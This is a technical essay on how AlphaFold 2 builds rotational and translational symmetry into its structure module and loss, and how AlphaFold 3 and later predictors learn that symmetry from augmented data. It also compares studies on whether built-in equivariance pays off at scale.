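AlphaFold 1 predicted distances between pairs of amino acids, which don't depend on the protein's position or orientation, and then used gradient descent to fit the chain to those distances. AlphaFold 2 predicts coordinates directly, so errors in the coordinates can train the whole network. But coordinates change when the protein rotates, and an ordinary network would have to learn to handle that, which Dauparas and Fuchs (2020), in *AlphaFold 2 & Equivariance*, consider a hard problem in its own right. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) recalls that after AlphaFold 1 the team spent time predicting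 structures without evolutionary information to learn how to build physics into the network.

### What there is to rotate

A protein sequence has no orientation, so every rotation and translation leaves it unchanged, which makes it an extreme case of the perfectly symmetric inputs discussed earlier. An equivariant function from sequences to coordinates would have to return coordinates that no rotation or translation changes, and no such coordinates exist. AlphaFold 2 as a whole therefore cannot be equivariant in the sense of f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x).

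AlphaFold 2 supplies the missing information by starting its construction from an arbitrary position and orientation. The equivariance equation applies to the structure module, the part of the network that builds the protein from there. Rotating the starting position would rotate the finished protein by the same amount and leave it otherwise unchanged. The choice of starting position is harmless because, as Dauparas and Fuchs note, a protein floating freely in solution has the same energy in every position and orientation.

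### Features without a pose

The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, comes before the structure module and does most of the computation. It keeps two tables. The MSA representation has a list of numbers for each residue (an amino acid in a chain) in each of the aligned sequences. The pair representation has a list for each pair of residues in the target protein. The entry for a pair initially contains only the types of the two amino acids and their separation along the chain, with separations above 32 counted as 32 (Hayduk, 2026, *The Annotated AlphaFold2*).

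Both tables change in every block, largely through attention. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each item. The better one item's query matches another's key, the more weight the other's value gets in the first item's new features. The Evoformer applies attention along each sequence, using the pair representation to adjust the weights, and then down each column of the alignment. To pass information from the alignment to the pair representation, it multiplies the features of two columns, combines the products over all the sequences and adds the result to the entry for that pair of residues. This lets the network detect positions that vary together.

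None of these steps uses coordinates. When AlphaFold 2 uses a known structure of a related protein as a template, that structure enters as distances and bond-rotation angles, which don't depend on its pose. The Evoformer's features are invariant under rotation and translation only because its inputs already are.

Much of the folding seems to happen at this stage. Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a separate structure module to each of the 48 blocks, to see what structure each block's features implied. With four passes through the network, this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For the bacterial protein LmrP, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the structure changed several times, and the network needed nearly its full depth to find the right one.

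### A coordinate system for each residue

The structure module represents the backbone as a set of frames, one for each residue i:

T_i = (R_i, t_i).

The origin t_i is the position of the residue's central carbon atom, Cα. The rotation R_i gives the directions of three perpendicular axes, fixed by Cα and its two backbone neighbours, a nitrogen N and a carbon C. One axis lies along a bond, the second lies in the plane of the three atoms, and the third is perpendicular to that plane. A point x in the residue's own coordinates has the global position

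T_i ∘ x = R_i x + t_i,

and applying one frame after another gives (R₁, t₁) ∘ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁R₂, R₁t₂ + t₁).

All the frames start at the same point with the same orientation, so at first there is no structure. The orientations matter because, if the module tracked only positions, rotation about the starting point would leave the initial state unchanged, and a rotation-equivariant layer could never move any residue away from that point.

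Eight blocks with shared weights then refine the frames, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. Each block first updates a list of features s_i for every residue, then uses the new features to move the frames. The initial s_i comes from the first row of the MSA representation, which belongs to the target protein.

### Invariant point attention

The layer that updates the features is invariant point attention (IPA). Besides ordinary queries, keys and values, it computes several points in space for each residue, in that residue's own coordinates. Let x_ip be the query points of residue i and y_jp the key points of residue j, with p running over the points. The weight that residue i gives to residue j is

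a_ij = softmax_j { √(1/3) [ q_iᵀk_j/√c + b_ij − (γw/2) Σ_p ‖T_i ∘ x_ip − T_j ∘ y_jp‖² ] }.

*Flash Invariant Point Attention* (Liu, Elaldi and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula with different names for the points and constants. The formula describes one head, which is one of several such calculations that the network runs in parallel.

- q_iᵀk_j/√c is the match between ordinary query and key vectors, both of length c.
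- b_ij comes from the pair representation. It can raise the weight if the Evoformer's features suggest that i and j interact.
- The last term converts the points to global positions and subtracts their squared distances. The network learns the factor γ, which is positive, while w is a constant that depends on the number of points.
- The softmax exponentiates the expression in braces for each j and divides by the total over all j, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

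The distance term can only lower a weight. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (AlQuraishi, 2021), a commentary by a reviewer of the original article, argues that the term likely favors nearby residues, because a point far from its own residue would have to land in exactly the right place to match.

The layer then forms three weighted averages, one of the ordinary values v_j, one of the pair features z_ij, and one of value points m_jp. The last of these it converts back to the coordinates of residue i:

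o_ip = T_i⁻¹ ∘ Σ_j a_ij (T_j ∘ m_jp).

A linear layer combines the three averages, along with the lengths of the vectors o_ip, into the feature update.

#### Why a global movement cancels

Let G = (Q, s) rotate the whole protein by Q and shift it by s. Every frame T_i becomes G ∘ T_i, while the features s_i and z_ij, and everything computed from them, stay the same. The difference between a query point and a key point becomes

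G ∘ T_i ∘ x_ip − G ∘ T_j ∘ y_jp = Q(T_i ∘ x_ip − T_j ∘ y_jp).

The shift s cancels and Q preserves lengths, so every squared distance stays the same. The other two terms do not involve the frames, so all the weights a_ij stay the same too.

The average of the value points does move in global coordinates. Because the weights add up to 1, the average of the shifted points is the shifted average, and

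(G ∘ T_i)⁻¹ ∘ Σ_j a_ij (G ∘ T_j ∘ m_jp) = T_i⁻¹ ∘ G⁻¹ ∘ G ∘ Σ_j a_ij (T_j ∘ m_jp) = o_ip.

The layer's whole output is thus invariant, for any weights the network might learn.

Two residues in a plane are enough to check this. Residue 1 sits at the origin with its axes unrotated. Residue 2 sits at (3, 1) with its axes rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. Each residue's points are given in its own coordinates. Residue 1 has the query point (2, 0), the key point (1, 0) and the value point (0, 1). Residue 2 has the key point (1, 0) and the value point (0, −1). A global movement then rotates everything a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin and shifts it by (10, 0), so that (x, y) goes to (10 − y, x).

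| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Position of residue 1 | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Position of residue 2 | (3, 1) | (9, 3) |
| Query point of residue 1 | (2, 0) | (10, 2) |
| Key point of residue 1 | (1, 0) | (10, 1) |
| Key point of residue 2 | (3, 2) | (8, 3) |
| Squared distance from the query to key 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance from the query to key 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Value point of residue 1 | (0, 1) | (9, 0) |
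| Value point of residue 2 | (4, 1) | (9, 4) |
| Weighted average of the value points | (0.48, 1) | (9, 0.48) |
| The same average in residue 1's coordinates | (0.48, 1) | (0.48, 1) |

If the first two terms of the formula are equal for both residues and the constants make the distance term −½ times the squared distance, the softmax of −0.5 and −2.5 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Converting the last average back after the movement means subtracting (10, 0) from (9, 0.48), which leaves (−1, 0.48), and then undoing the quarter turn.

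In practice, the equality holds up to rounding error. Liu and colleagues passed random point clouds through a single IPA layer and found that rotating and shifting the clouds changed the output by less than 10⁻⁶. Their own version rearranges the formula so that memory use grows linearly with chain length instead of quadratically, and its output changed by less than 10⁻³.

Before DeepMind published the details, Dauparas and Fuchs guessed that AlphaFold 2 used something like their own SE(3)-Transformer, whose layers carry vectors and more complicated rotating quantities through the whole network. IPA is simpler because it uses geometry inside the layer and passes on only invariant numbers.

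### Moving the frames

To move a residue, the structure module computes six numbers from its features s_i. Three of them, b, c and d, define a rotation through the quaternion (1, b, c, d), scaled to length 1, and the other three are a shift. If all six are zero the frame stays where it is, which is how training begins. Together they make up a small movement U_i, and the new frame is

T_i′ = T_i ∘ U_i.

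Since U_i comes on the right, it acts along the residue's own axes. A global movement G changes T_i to G ∘ T_i but does not change U_i, because U_i depends only on invariant features. The new frame is then G ∘ T_i ∘ U_i = G ∘ T_i′, so the update is equivariant.

Suppose the update moves residue 2 in the example one unit along its own second axis. Before the global movement, that axis points left, so the residue goes from (3, 1) to (2, 1). Afterwards, the axis points down, so the residue goes from (9, 3) to (9, 2), which is where the global movement takes (2, 1). If the update had instead moved the residue one unit up the page, it would have gone to (3, 2) before the global movement and (9, 4) after it. The global movement takes (3, 2) to (8, 3), not (9, 4), so the two versions of the protein would no longer have the same shape.

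The same argument applies to each of the eight blocks. AlphaFold 2 then computes the positions of the remaining atoms from each residue's frame, known bond lengths and bond angles, and up to seven torsion angles, which describe rotations about bonds. It predicts the torsion angles from the invariant features, so every atom moves with its residue's frame.

### A loss that ignores pose but detects mirror images

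The true structure in the Protein Data Bank has an arbitrary pose too. If the training loss simply compared coordinates, it would punish a perfect prediction for facing the wrong way. AlphaFold 2's main loss, the frame-aligned point error (FAPE), avoids this by comparing the two structures from the viewpoint of every residue. With hats for the true structure, it is in essence

FAPE = average over frames k and atoms i of min( d_max, ‖T_k⁻¹ ∘ x_i − T̂_k⁻¹ ∘ x̂_i‖ ).

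Each term is the distance between atom i's predicted and true positions, each measured relative to residue k in the same structure. The cap d_max stops a badly misplaced part of the chain from dominating the average. Rotating or translating the predicted structure doesn't change the loss, because its frames and atoms move together. The same holds for the true structure, so FAPE stays the same when either structure moves alone. This is more than the orbit-error theorem requires, since the theorem only needs a loss that stays the same when both move together.

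A loss that compared only the distances between atoms would also ignore pose, but it would be zero for the mirror image of the correct protein. FAPE is not, and the reason lies in the third axis of each frame. Let e₁ and e₂ be the first two axes of a residue and e₃ = e₁ × e₂ the third, given by the cross product. A reflection M turns the first two into Me₁ and Me₂, but the cross product of reflected vectors has the opposite sign from the reflected cross product:

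(Me₁) × (Me₂) = −M(e₁ × e₂) = −Me₃.

An atom displaced from the residue by the vector d has local coordinates (e₁·d, e₂·d, e₃·d), which become (e₁·d, e₂·d, −e₃·d) in the mirror image. An atom at (1, 2, 1.5), in ångströms, would appear at (1, 2, −1.5), an error of 3 ångströms, although its distance from the residue is unchanged. The mirror image would have a FAPE of zero only if every atom lay in the plane of every residue's three backbone atoms, and no real protein comes close to that.

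Jumper and colleagues call the FAPE loss the main source of chirality in AlphaFold. So the network's architecture guarantees SE(3) symmetry, which excludes reflections, but its tendency to predict the correct hand comes largely from training. The proof above does not rule out predicting a helix that winds the wrong way.

### Symmetries and other structural assumptions

Besides rotation and translation, the design has other regularities, a few of which are symmetries in the strict sense. The Evoformer uses only differences between residue numbers, so adding 100 to every residue number leaves its features unchanged. Once AlphaFold 2 has selected the related sequences, their order below the first row also doesn't matter, because the layers process all these rows in the same way.

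A third case concerns side chains that look the same after a half turn. The turn swaps the names of two or more atoms, so a correct prediction could still disagree with the database's labels. Jumper and colleagues rename the ambiguous atoms in the true structure where necessary when computing the loss.

The triangle updates belong to a different category. Three residues form a triangle, so if residues 1 and 2 are 4 ångströms apart and residues 2 and 3 are 5 ångströms apart, then 1 and 3 can be at most 9 ångströms apart. The pair representation has a separate entry for each side, and the network has to make the entries agree. In the simpler kind of triangle update, the change to the entry for residues i and j has the form

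Σ_k a_ik b_jk,

where a and b are numbers computed from the entries for the other two sides, and k runs over all third residues. Another kind of update uses attention to the same end. Neither imposes the triangle inequality, and the network could still predict 12 ångströms for the third side. AlQuraishi draws a general lesson from this, that designers can put geometric knowledge into the paths along which information flows instead of enforcing it as a constraint. No transformation of the input corresponds to a triangle update, so there is no orbit and no guarantee about unseen inputs.

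In recycling, AlphaFold 2 runs the whole network, feeds the results back in and runs it again, up to three more times. The features remain independent of pose because the predicted structure re-enters the Evoformer as distances between residues. Repetition alone would not ensure this, so recycling is not a symmetry either.

Fuchs, Wagstaff and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of repetition separately from that of symmetry in *Iterative SE(3)-Transformers*. They trained equivariant networks with the same number of parameters to arrange ten particles so as to minimise an energy. One kind predicted the final positions in a single pass, while the other updated them three times before the end of the calculation and recomputed the distances in between. The average energy was 0.094 for the single pass and 0.059 for the repeated updates, compared with 0.062 for plain gradient descent. This is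 a toy problem, but the result shows that repeated refinement can help a network whose symmetry is already exact.

AlphaFold 2 builds in rotational symmetry exactly but enforces the bonds between neighbouring residues only approximately. Although every protein chain is connected, the structure module treats the residues as free-floating bodies and often breaks the chain while it works, because this lets it adjust all parts at once. A penalty late in training discourages broken bonds, and a final adjustment with a physical energy model repairs those that remain, though it does not improve accuracy on the usual measures. The designers apparently had practical reasons for treating both rotation and bonds as they did.

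### What happened without IPA

Jumper and colleagues tested the parts of the design by ablation, removing a component, retraining the network and measuring the change in accuracy. They used two test sets. The first was 87 domains (compact sections of proteins) from the 2020 CASP round, scored by GDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many residues lie close to their true positions after the predicted and true structures are superposed. The second was 2,261 chains from the Protein Data Bank for which earlier structures offered little help, scored by lDDT-Cα, which compares distances between nearby Cα atoms and needs no superposition.

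The baseline was the average of three training runs with different random seeds. Jumper and colleagues compared it with these variants:

- no template structures;
- no extra training target for the distances between residues;
- statistics for pairs of columns in place of the alignment itself;
- no IPA, with the structure computed directly from the features s_i;
- no training to fill in masked parts of the alignment;
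- no recycling;
- ordinary attention in place of the triangle updates and related mechanisms;
- no training signal from the predicted structure to the rest of the network;
- neither IPA nor recycling.

Another variant added self-distillation, in which the network also trains on its own confident predictions for about 350,000 sequences of unknown structure. This improved accuracy considerably.

Jumper and colleagues plotted the differences from the baseline instead of tabulating them. The axes extend to 20 GDT points below the baseline for the CASP domains and 4 lDDT points for the other chains, which roughly indicates the size of the largest losses. Removing IPA alone made little difference, a result AlQuraishi found "shocking" even though he had expected less of IPA than many others did. Removing both IPA and recycling reduced accuracy considerably, most of all for proteins with few known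 relatives.

This is probably because the two components overlap. Both let the network look at a draft of the structure and correct it, so each can partly replace the other. AlQuraishi reads the chart as showing that recycling, too, could be removed with almost no loss of accuracy as long as IPA stayed, but this is doubtful. The article says that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy, and a reader of AlQuraishi's post objected that the chart shows a large drop without it.

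Jumper and colleagues reran the trained networks on the CASP proteins without one or both of BFD and MGnify, two large sequence databases that supply evolutionary data. Accuracy fell by 0.4 GDT points without BFD, 0.7 without MGnify and 6.1 without both. It hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. The two kinds of triangle update were also partly interchangeable. Networks with only attention updates or only multiplicative ones still reached high accuracy, though networks with both did better.

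### What the ablations leave open

The ablation of IPA does not show how much AlphaFold 2 needs its built-in symmetry, because it leaves much of that symmetry in place and removes other features as well. As AlQuraishi describes it, the variant without IPA outputs coordinates in one specific global reference frame, with no explicitly invariant step in between. But much of the design still does not depend on pose. The Evoformer has no coordinates, recycling returns the structure as distances, and FAPE is unaffected by the pose of the prediction. The variant also lacks attention in three dimensions, including the preference for nearby residues and the direct use of pair features while the structure takes shape, and none of these is a symmetry.

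A cleaner test would keep all of that and break only the invariance, for example by giving the attention layer each residue's raw global coordinates. The article's ablations include no such variant. AlphaFold 3 comes closer, since it dropped IPA and learns from rotated copies, but it also changed much else. Observations of how AlphaFold 2 performed with various modifications partly motivated AlphaFold 3's new design, according to Abramson (2024).

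The ablations also provide little evidence about data efficiency. Jumper and colleagues credit their physical and geometric assumptions with letting the network learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known structures. A correct symmetry should have this benefit, but measuring it would have required training the variants on sets of structures of different sizes. A network trained on the full archive may have enough examples to make up for a missing assumption.

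Even a perfect ablation of the symmetry would measure its effect on accuracy, not whether the symmetry is guaranteed. If a version of AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes that depended on the orientation of the starting frames, the fault would never appear in normal use, because every run begins from the same frames. GDT and lDDT would not detect it either, because both are unaffected by the pose of the finished structure. This version and the original could have identical scores on all 87 domains and all 2,261 chains.

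The difference would matter to someone who started the structure module from an existing structure, which could be in any orientation, say to refine a rough model from an experiment. With the exact version, the user knows before running it that the orientation will not affect the refined shape. With the other version, the user would have to try many orientations and could never try them all. A biologist who enters only a sequence has no orientation to vary, so the guarantee covers no new inputs for that use.

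## AlphaFold 3 and learning the symmetry from data

The part of AlphaFold 3 that places atoms has no built-in rotational symmetry. It trains on structures in random positions and orientations, and has to learn from them that a molecule's shape does not depend on either. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) presents the system as a single model for complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, small molecules, ions and chemically modified residues. AlphaFold 3 outperformed specialised tools in all but one category, and predicted single proteins more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes. High accuracy therefore doesn't require built-in symmetry. It is less clear whether built-in symmetry would have improved AlphaFold 3 further, or whether the learned symmetry holds for molecules unlike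 those in the training data.

### From frames to diffusion

AlphaFold 3 keeps the general plan of AlphaFold 2. A trunk of 48 blocks builds a pair representation, and a second part turns it into coordinates. The trunk does much less with the alignment of related sequences than the Evoformer did, but the bigger change is that a diffusion model replaces the structure module as the second part.

AlphaFold 3 generates structures with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. During training, the network receives the true positions of all the atoms with random displacements added, and learns to recover the true positions using the trunk's features as a guide. Small displacements train it to correct details such as bond lengths, while large ones train it to work out the overall arrangement. To predict a new structure, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Different random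 starts can give different structures, so the model produces a distribution of answers.

The diffusion module treats coordinates as plain numbers, without residue frames or equivariant layers. Random rotations and translations of the coordinates stop it from relying on any particular pose. In the main phase of training, it also trains on 48 noisy structures per example, or 12,288 per batch of 256 examples.

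Symmetry means something slightly different here than in AlphaFold 2. Let D be the denoising network and x the noisy coordinates, with the trunk's features held fixed. Rotational equivariance then requires

D(Rx) = R D(x) for every rotation R.

The starting noise is equally likely in every orientation. If D satisfies the equation, each denoising step preserves this property, so the model produces any shape equally often in all orientations. Otherwise, some orientations of the noise may lead to better shapes than others.

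Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Preserving Diffusion Models via Target Symmetrization*, prove that the best possible denoiser for a dataset containing every transformed copy is exactly equivariant. One of their test cases, which has a single data point, makes this easy to see. The data point is the number 1, and the symmetry changes the sign. Without augmentation, the best guess at the original value is always 1, even if the noisy value is −3, so D(−x) is not −D(x). Augmentation adds the copy −1. The best guess is now an average of 1 and −1, weighted by how well each explains the noisy value x. For noise of variance σ², this gives

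D(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)).

With σ = 1, D(0.5) is 0.46 and D(−0.5) is −0.46, as equivariance requires. A real network learns from a finite number of random copies, so it only approximates this ideal, and the proof does not establish how closely.

#### Why DeepMind dropped the frames

Abramson and colleagues give several reasons for the new design. They found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly. Frames and torsion angles also suit amino acids better than molecules in general; a metal ion, for example, is a single point with no axes to define a frame. AlphaFold 2 needed carefully tuned penalties to keep its bonds plausible, whereas a diffusion model produces sharp local geometry even when the position of a group of atoms is uncertain.

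The AlphaFold 3 paper also reports that the architecture did not need invariance or equivariance to global rotations and translations, and that it omits them for simplicity. The model therefore reached high accuracy without them, but an equivariant version of the same diffusion module might have been more accurate, or reached the same accuracy with less training.

AlphaFold 3 still depends partly on the older design, because it learned in part from structures predicted by its predecessor, AlphaFold-Multimer. Diffusion models tend to invent compact structure in disordered parts of a protein, and Abramson and colleagues added these predictions to the training data to discourage this.

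### Mirror images and overlapping atoms

AlphaFold 3 sometimes gets the handedness of a molecule wrong. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, the rate of such errors was 4.4%. These errors remained even though the input includes reference structures with the correct handedness and Abramson and colleagues penalised errors when choosing among the 25 candidates they generated for each complex. They divided a candidate's ranking score by 100 if its small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. In one of the remaining errors, the model predicted the alpha form of a sugar instead of the beta form, which differs at one carbon atom.

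As with AlphaFold 2, exact rotational symmetry would not guarantee the correct handedness. If the diffusion module were also equivariant to reflections, it would produce left-handed and right-handed versions of a structure equally often, unless its other inputs specified the handedness.

Training data may offer another remedy. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* describes RF3, a predictor whose training data include experimental structures with inverted handedness. RF3 and AlphaFold 3 both predicted the handedness of significantly more chiral centres in small molecules correctly than Boltz-2, an open-source predictor. The difference between RF3 and AlphaFold 3 was not significant (p = 0.064), so the comparison doesn't establish how much the inverted structures helped.

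AlphaFold 3 also sometimes places atoms on top of each other. In extreme cases, whole chains overlap in complexes made of identical chains. Penalising overlaps in the ranking made them rarer, and almost all those that remained occurred in complexes of proteins and nucleic acids with more than 100 nucleotides and more than 2,000 residues in total. Built-in rotational symmetry would not prevent these errors, because two chains that overlap in one orientation overlap in every orientation.

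### What later predictors chose

Some later systems went further than AlphaFold 3 in removing geometric design, while others put it back. *SimpleFold (2025)* uses only general-purpose transformer blocks, with no pair representation or triangle updates, and learns symmetries from the training data. It generates structures by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. The paper describes the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, as competitive on standard folding tasks, but does not claim that it is the most accurate. This result suggests that a predictor can do well with very little built-in geometry.

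*Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025), a model from Genesis Molecular AI, predicts how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Unlike AlphaFold 3, it builds symmetry into its diffusion module, which consists of SO(3)-equivariant transformer blocks. Its trunk is invariant to rotation and translation. Pearl combines this built-in symmetry with training on augmented data.

In October 2025, Pearl succeeded on 85.2% of the complexes in Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of recent protein structures with bound molecules, while AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 74.4%. Success meant that at least one of five samples was physically plausible and placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position. On PoseBusters, Pearl succeeded on 84.7% and Boltz-1x, the next best, on 74.2%. AlphaFold 3's 60.4% on that benchmark is not comparable, because it comes from the single candidate with the highest confidence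 score.

Pearl's lead is weak evidence for equivariance because Pearl differed in several other ways. Dobles and colleagues trained it on a large set of synthetic complexes, used a five-stage training schedule, and let it use templates that include bound molecules. In experiments with a smaller version, the success rate rose steadily as they added synthetic data. They only hypothesise that the equivariant module contributed significantly to Pearl's performance on new cases.

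### The arguments for learning and for building in

Rotation is unusually easy to teach a model, because rotated copies with correct answers take almost no computation to generate. Designers can then use a standard transformer, which runs efficiently on existing hardware and accepts any kind of input. Equivariant layers often split the calculation into many small steps that leave a graphics processor partly idle. Tong and colleagues add that equivariant diffusion models can be hard to train because their gradients are noisy.

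Another argument is historical. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) connects the preference for learning symmetry from data with Rich Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research. The lesson is that methods with hand-designed knowledge tend to lose in the long run to general methods that use more computation. If so, built-in symmetry might help small models but hold back large ones.

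The best argument for building symmetry in applies even when data is plentiful. An ordinary network has to use data, parameters and computation to rule out functions that treat some orientations differently from others, whereas an equivariant network excludes them from the start. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an equivariant network may therefore need fewer training steps even with unlimited data.

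Some uses also need more precision than augmentation can guarantee. A molecular simulation may apply a model millions of times in a row. If the predicted energy depends slightly on orientation, the resulting forces can make an isolated molecule start spinning. Exact invariance prevents this, even for molecules absent from the training data.

### Predicting collisions

Brehmer and colleagues tested these arguments on a problem with an exact symmetry. A physics simulator produced 400,000 sequences in which three to ten rigid objects moved under gravity and collided. Given the objects' positions at two moments, a network had to predict their positions at a third. The task is E(3)-equivariant as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

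The comparison was between a standard transformer and GATr, a transformer with E(3)-equivariant layers. Both treated the surface triangles of the objects as an unordered set, and both moved each object as a rigid whole, so neither network had an advantage in these respects. Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For each budget, Brehmer and colleagues trained networks of several sizes, and from all the results they estimated the lowest error L that C operations can achieve:

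L = 1.03 / C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer,

L = 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary transformer at every compute budget. The error is a squared distance, so halving it reduces the typical distance from the truth by about 30%. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as many operations to halve its error (2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13).

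This advantage did not grow with scale. According to the two formulas, the ratio of the errors falls from 2.3 at 10¹⁶ operations to 1.8 at 10¹⁹, and the curves would cross at around 10²⁷. The crossing point is unreliable because it is an extrapolation across eight orders of magnitude and the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap. But the experiment gives no reason to expect the gap to widen.

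Counting operations also ignores how fast a computer carries them out. GATr used many small operations, and two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. A slowdown of that size would cancel most of a thirteenfold saving in operations. Brehmer and colleagues think better software could reduce the difference, so their comparison is better evidence of what equivariant networks could achieve than of which network trains faster today.

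#### When augmentation closes the gap

In another experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the training computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the ordinary transformer performed far worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies, closed this gap when training repeated the data thousands of times. With enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still performed better. Augmentation therefore made up for a shortage of data but not for the extra computation that an ordinary network needs.

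AlphaFold 3 is probably closer to the case where augmentation works well. After 60,000 training steps of 256 examples each, it had processed more than 15 million examples. The Protein Data Bank has only about 250,000 entries, so even with predicted structures added, it must have trained on many structures repeatedly. This may be why random rotations were good enough.

### Predicting forces on atoms

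Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found an advantage that does grow with scale. They trained networks to predict energies and forces for 34 million structures of electrically neutral molecules, and in most experiments they used each structure once. As in the work on collisions, the error L followed a power law in the computation C, L = F / C^γ. A larger exponent γ means additional computation reduces the error faster. The last column of the table, calculated from γ, gives the factor by which computation must increase to halve the error.

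| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent γ | Factor to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions as plain numbers | 0.142 | 132 |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 55 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 |
| eSEN | vectors and higher-order geometric quantities | 0.403 | 5.6 |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time in hours on identical hardware. The more elaborate geometric networks again improved faster, so in this case their advantage was not just a result of measuring training compute by the number of operations.

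EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all equivariant by design, but EGNN's exponent is much closer to the unconstrained network's than to eSEN's. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than symmetry, most likely from what the layers can represent about the arrangement of atoms. eSEN's exponent also improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh allowed it more complex geometric quantities, which supports this explanation. They also point out that the rotation group has only three dimensions, while a molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates. Removing three of these could hardly change the exponent so much.

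In one experiment, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding a loss term that evaluated it on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent stayed the same, but each example took six times as much computation. By their estimate of the resulting shift, the error would be about 1.3 times as large for the same total computation (6^0.142 ≈ 1.29).

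In another experiment, they trained on 1% of the data, going through it 100 times. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted. Augmentation restored the exponent of about 0.14 that the network had achieved with fresh data, but eSEN still improved faster. This agrees with the results on collisions, where augmentation also served only as a substitute for new data.

The two studies differ on whether the benefit grows with scale and on how to divide additional computation between model size and data. According to the fitted curves for collisions, the best use of ten times as much computation is to double the size of the ordinary transformer and give it five times as much data. For the equivariant transformer, the best split is nearly the reverse. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model size and data should grow about equally for all four networks. The results evidently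 depend on the task and the type of network, so they are hard to apply to structure prediction. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used no ordinary transformers, which were unstable on their task, and every model had to fit on one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. They also left out denoising pretraining, which has helped other unconstrained models.

### Deeper and wider networks

Ramlaoui, Saulus and colleagues (2024) were surprised by AlphaFold 3's design and tested whether a deep network would learn a symmetry that wasn't built in. They used FAENet, an unconstrained network, to predict how strongly molecules bind to the surface of a catalyst. They gave one version each structure in a pose chosen at random from a few standard ones. They trained another on the original coordinates, varying its depth from 8 to 26 blocks.

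Rotating the input changed the second version's predicted energies by 110 to 121 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), and adding more blocks did not reduce this. With standard poses, the change was 19 to 30 meV. The prediction error was also somewhat higher without standard poses, at 554 to 608 meV compared with 525 to 546. However, the network without standard poses apparently did not train on rotated copies. The experiment therefore shows that extra depth did not make up for the lack of rotated examples, but it does not measure how well AlphaFold 3's method works.

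Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, made their networks wider instead. They built several versions of one architecture with different symmetries and trained them to label the parts of 3D objects, such as the wings of an aeroplane. All the training objects had a standard orientation. The scores in the table measure the overlap between predicted and true parts, out of 100.

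| Version | Standard orientation | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant to translation only | 85.3 | 31.4 |
| The same, but wider | 85.4 | 32.8 |
| SE(3)-equivariant | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| SE(3)-equivariant layers, with raw coordinates as an extra input | 85.3 | 36.7 |
| SE(3)-equivariant, with the object's pose as an extra input | 85.4 | 85.4 |

Widening the network made each pass through the data take about ten times as long and hardly changed the scores. Giving the equivariant layers raw coordinates as plain numbers broke the symmetry, and the network failed on rotated objects almost as badly as a network with no rotational symmetry. Giving the network the object's pose, which rotates with the object, let it use the standard orientation without losing the symmetry, but the user has to know the pose.

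On small molecules, Vadgama and colleagues found that symmetry improved accuracy even without rotating the test set. A model with only translation symmetry predicted dipole moments with an error of 22.1 thousandths of a debye. An SE(3)-equivariant version that used only distances reduced the error to 17.4, and one that also used directions reduced it to 10.4. Training the translation-only model for longer did not close the gap. As with the force fields, the choice of geometric features mattered at least as much as the symmetry.

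### Learned symmetry outside the training data

AlphaFold 3 trains on random rotations, so failures of networks trained without them are not evidence against it. The concern is that rotated copies teach a network about the orbits of its training examples but may teach it little about other orbits.

Suppose a molecule has one bond of length d, in ångströms, and points in a direction given by the angle θ. Its true energy, in some unit, is (d − 1)². The training data contain bonds of up to 1.1 ångströms in every orientation. A network could then learn

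E(d, θ) = (d − 1)² + max(0, d − 1.1) cos θ.

The second term is zero for every training example, so the network fits those examples perfectly and has zero equivariance error on them. But at 1.2 ångströms, the predicted energy varies between −0.06 and 0.14 as the molecule turns, although the true value is always 0.04. An invariant network could also predict the wrong energy for the longer bond, but it would predict the same energy in every orientation. Training may well favour simpler functions than this one, but augmentation alone does not exclude it.

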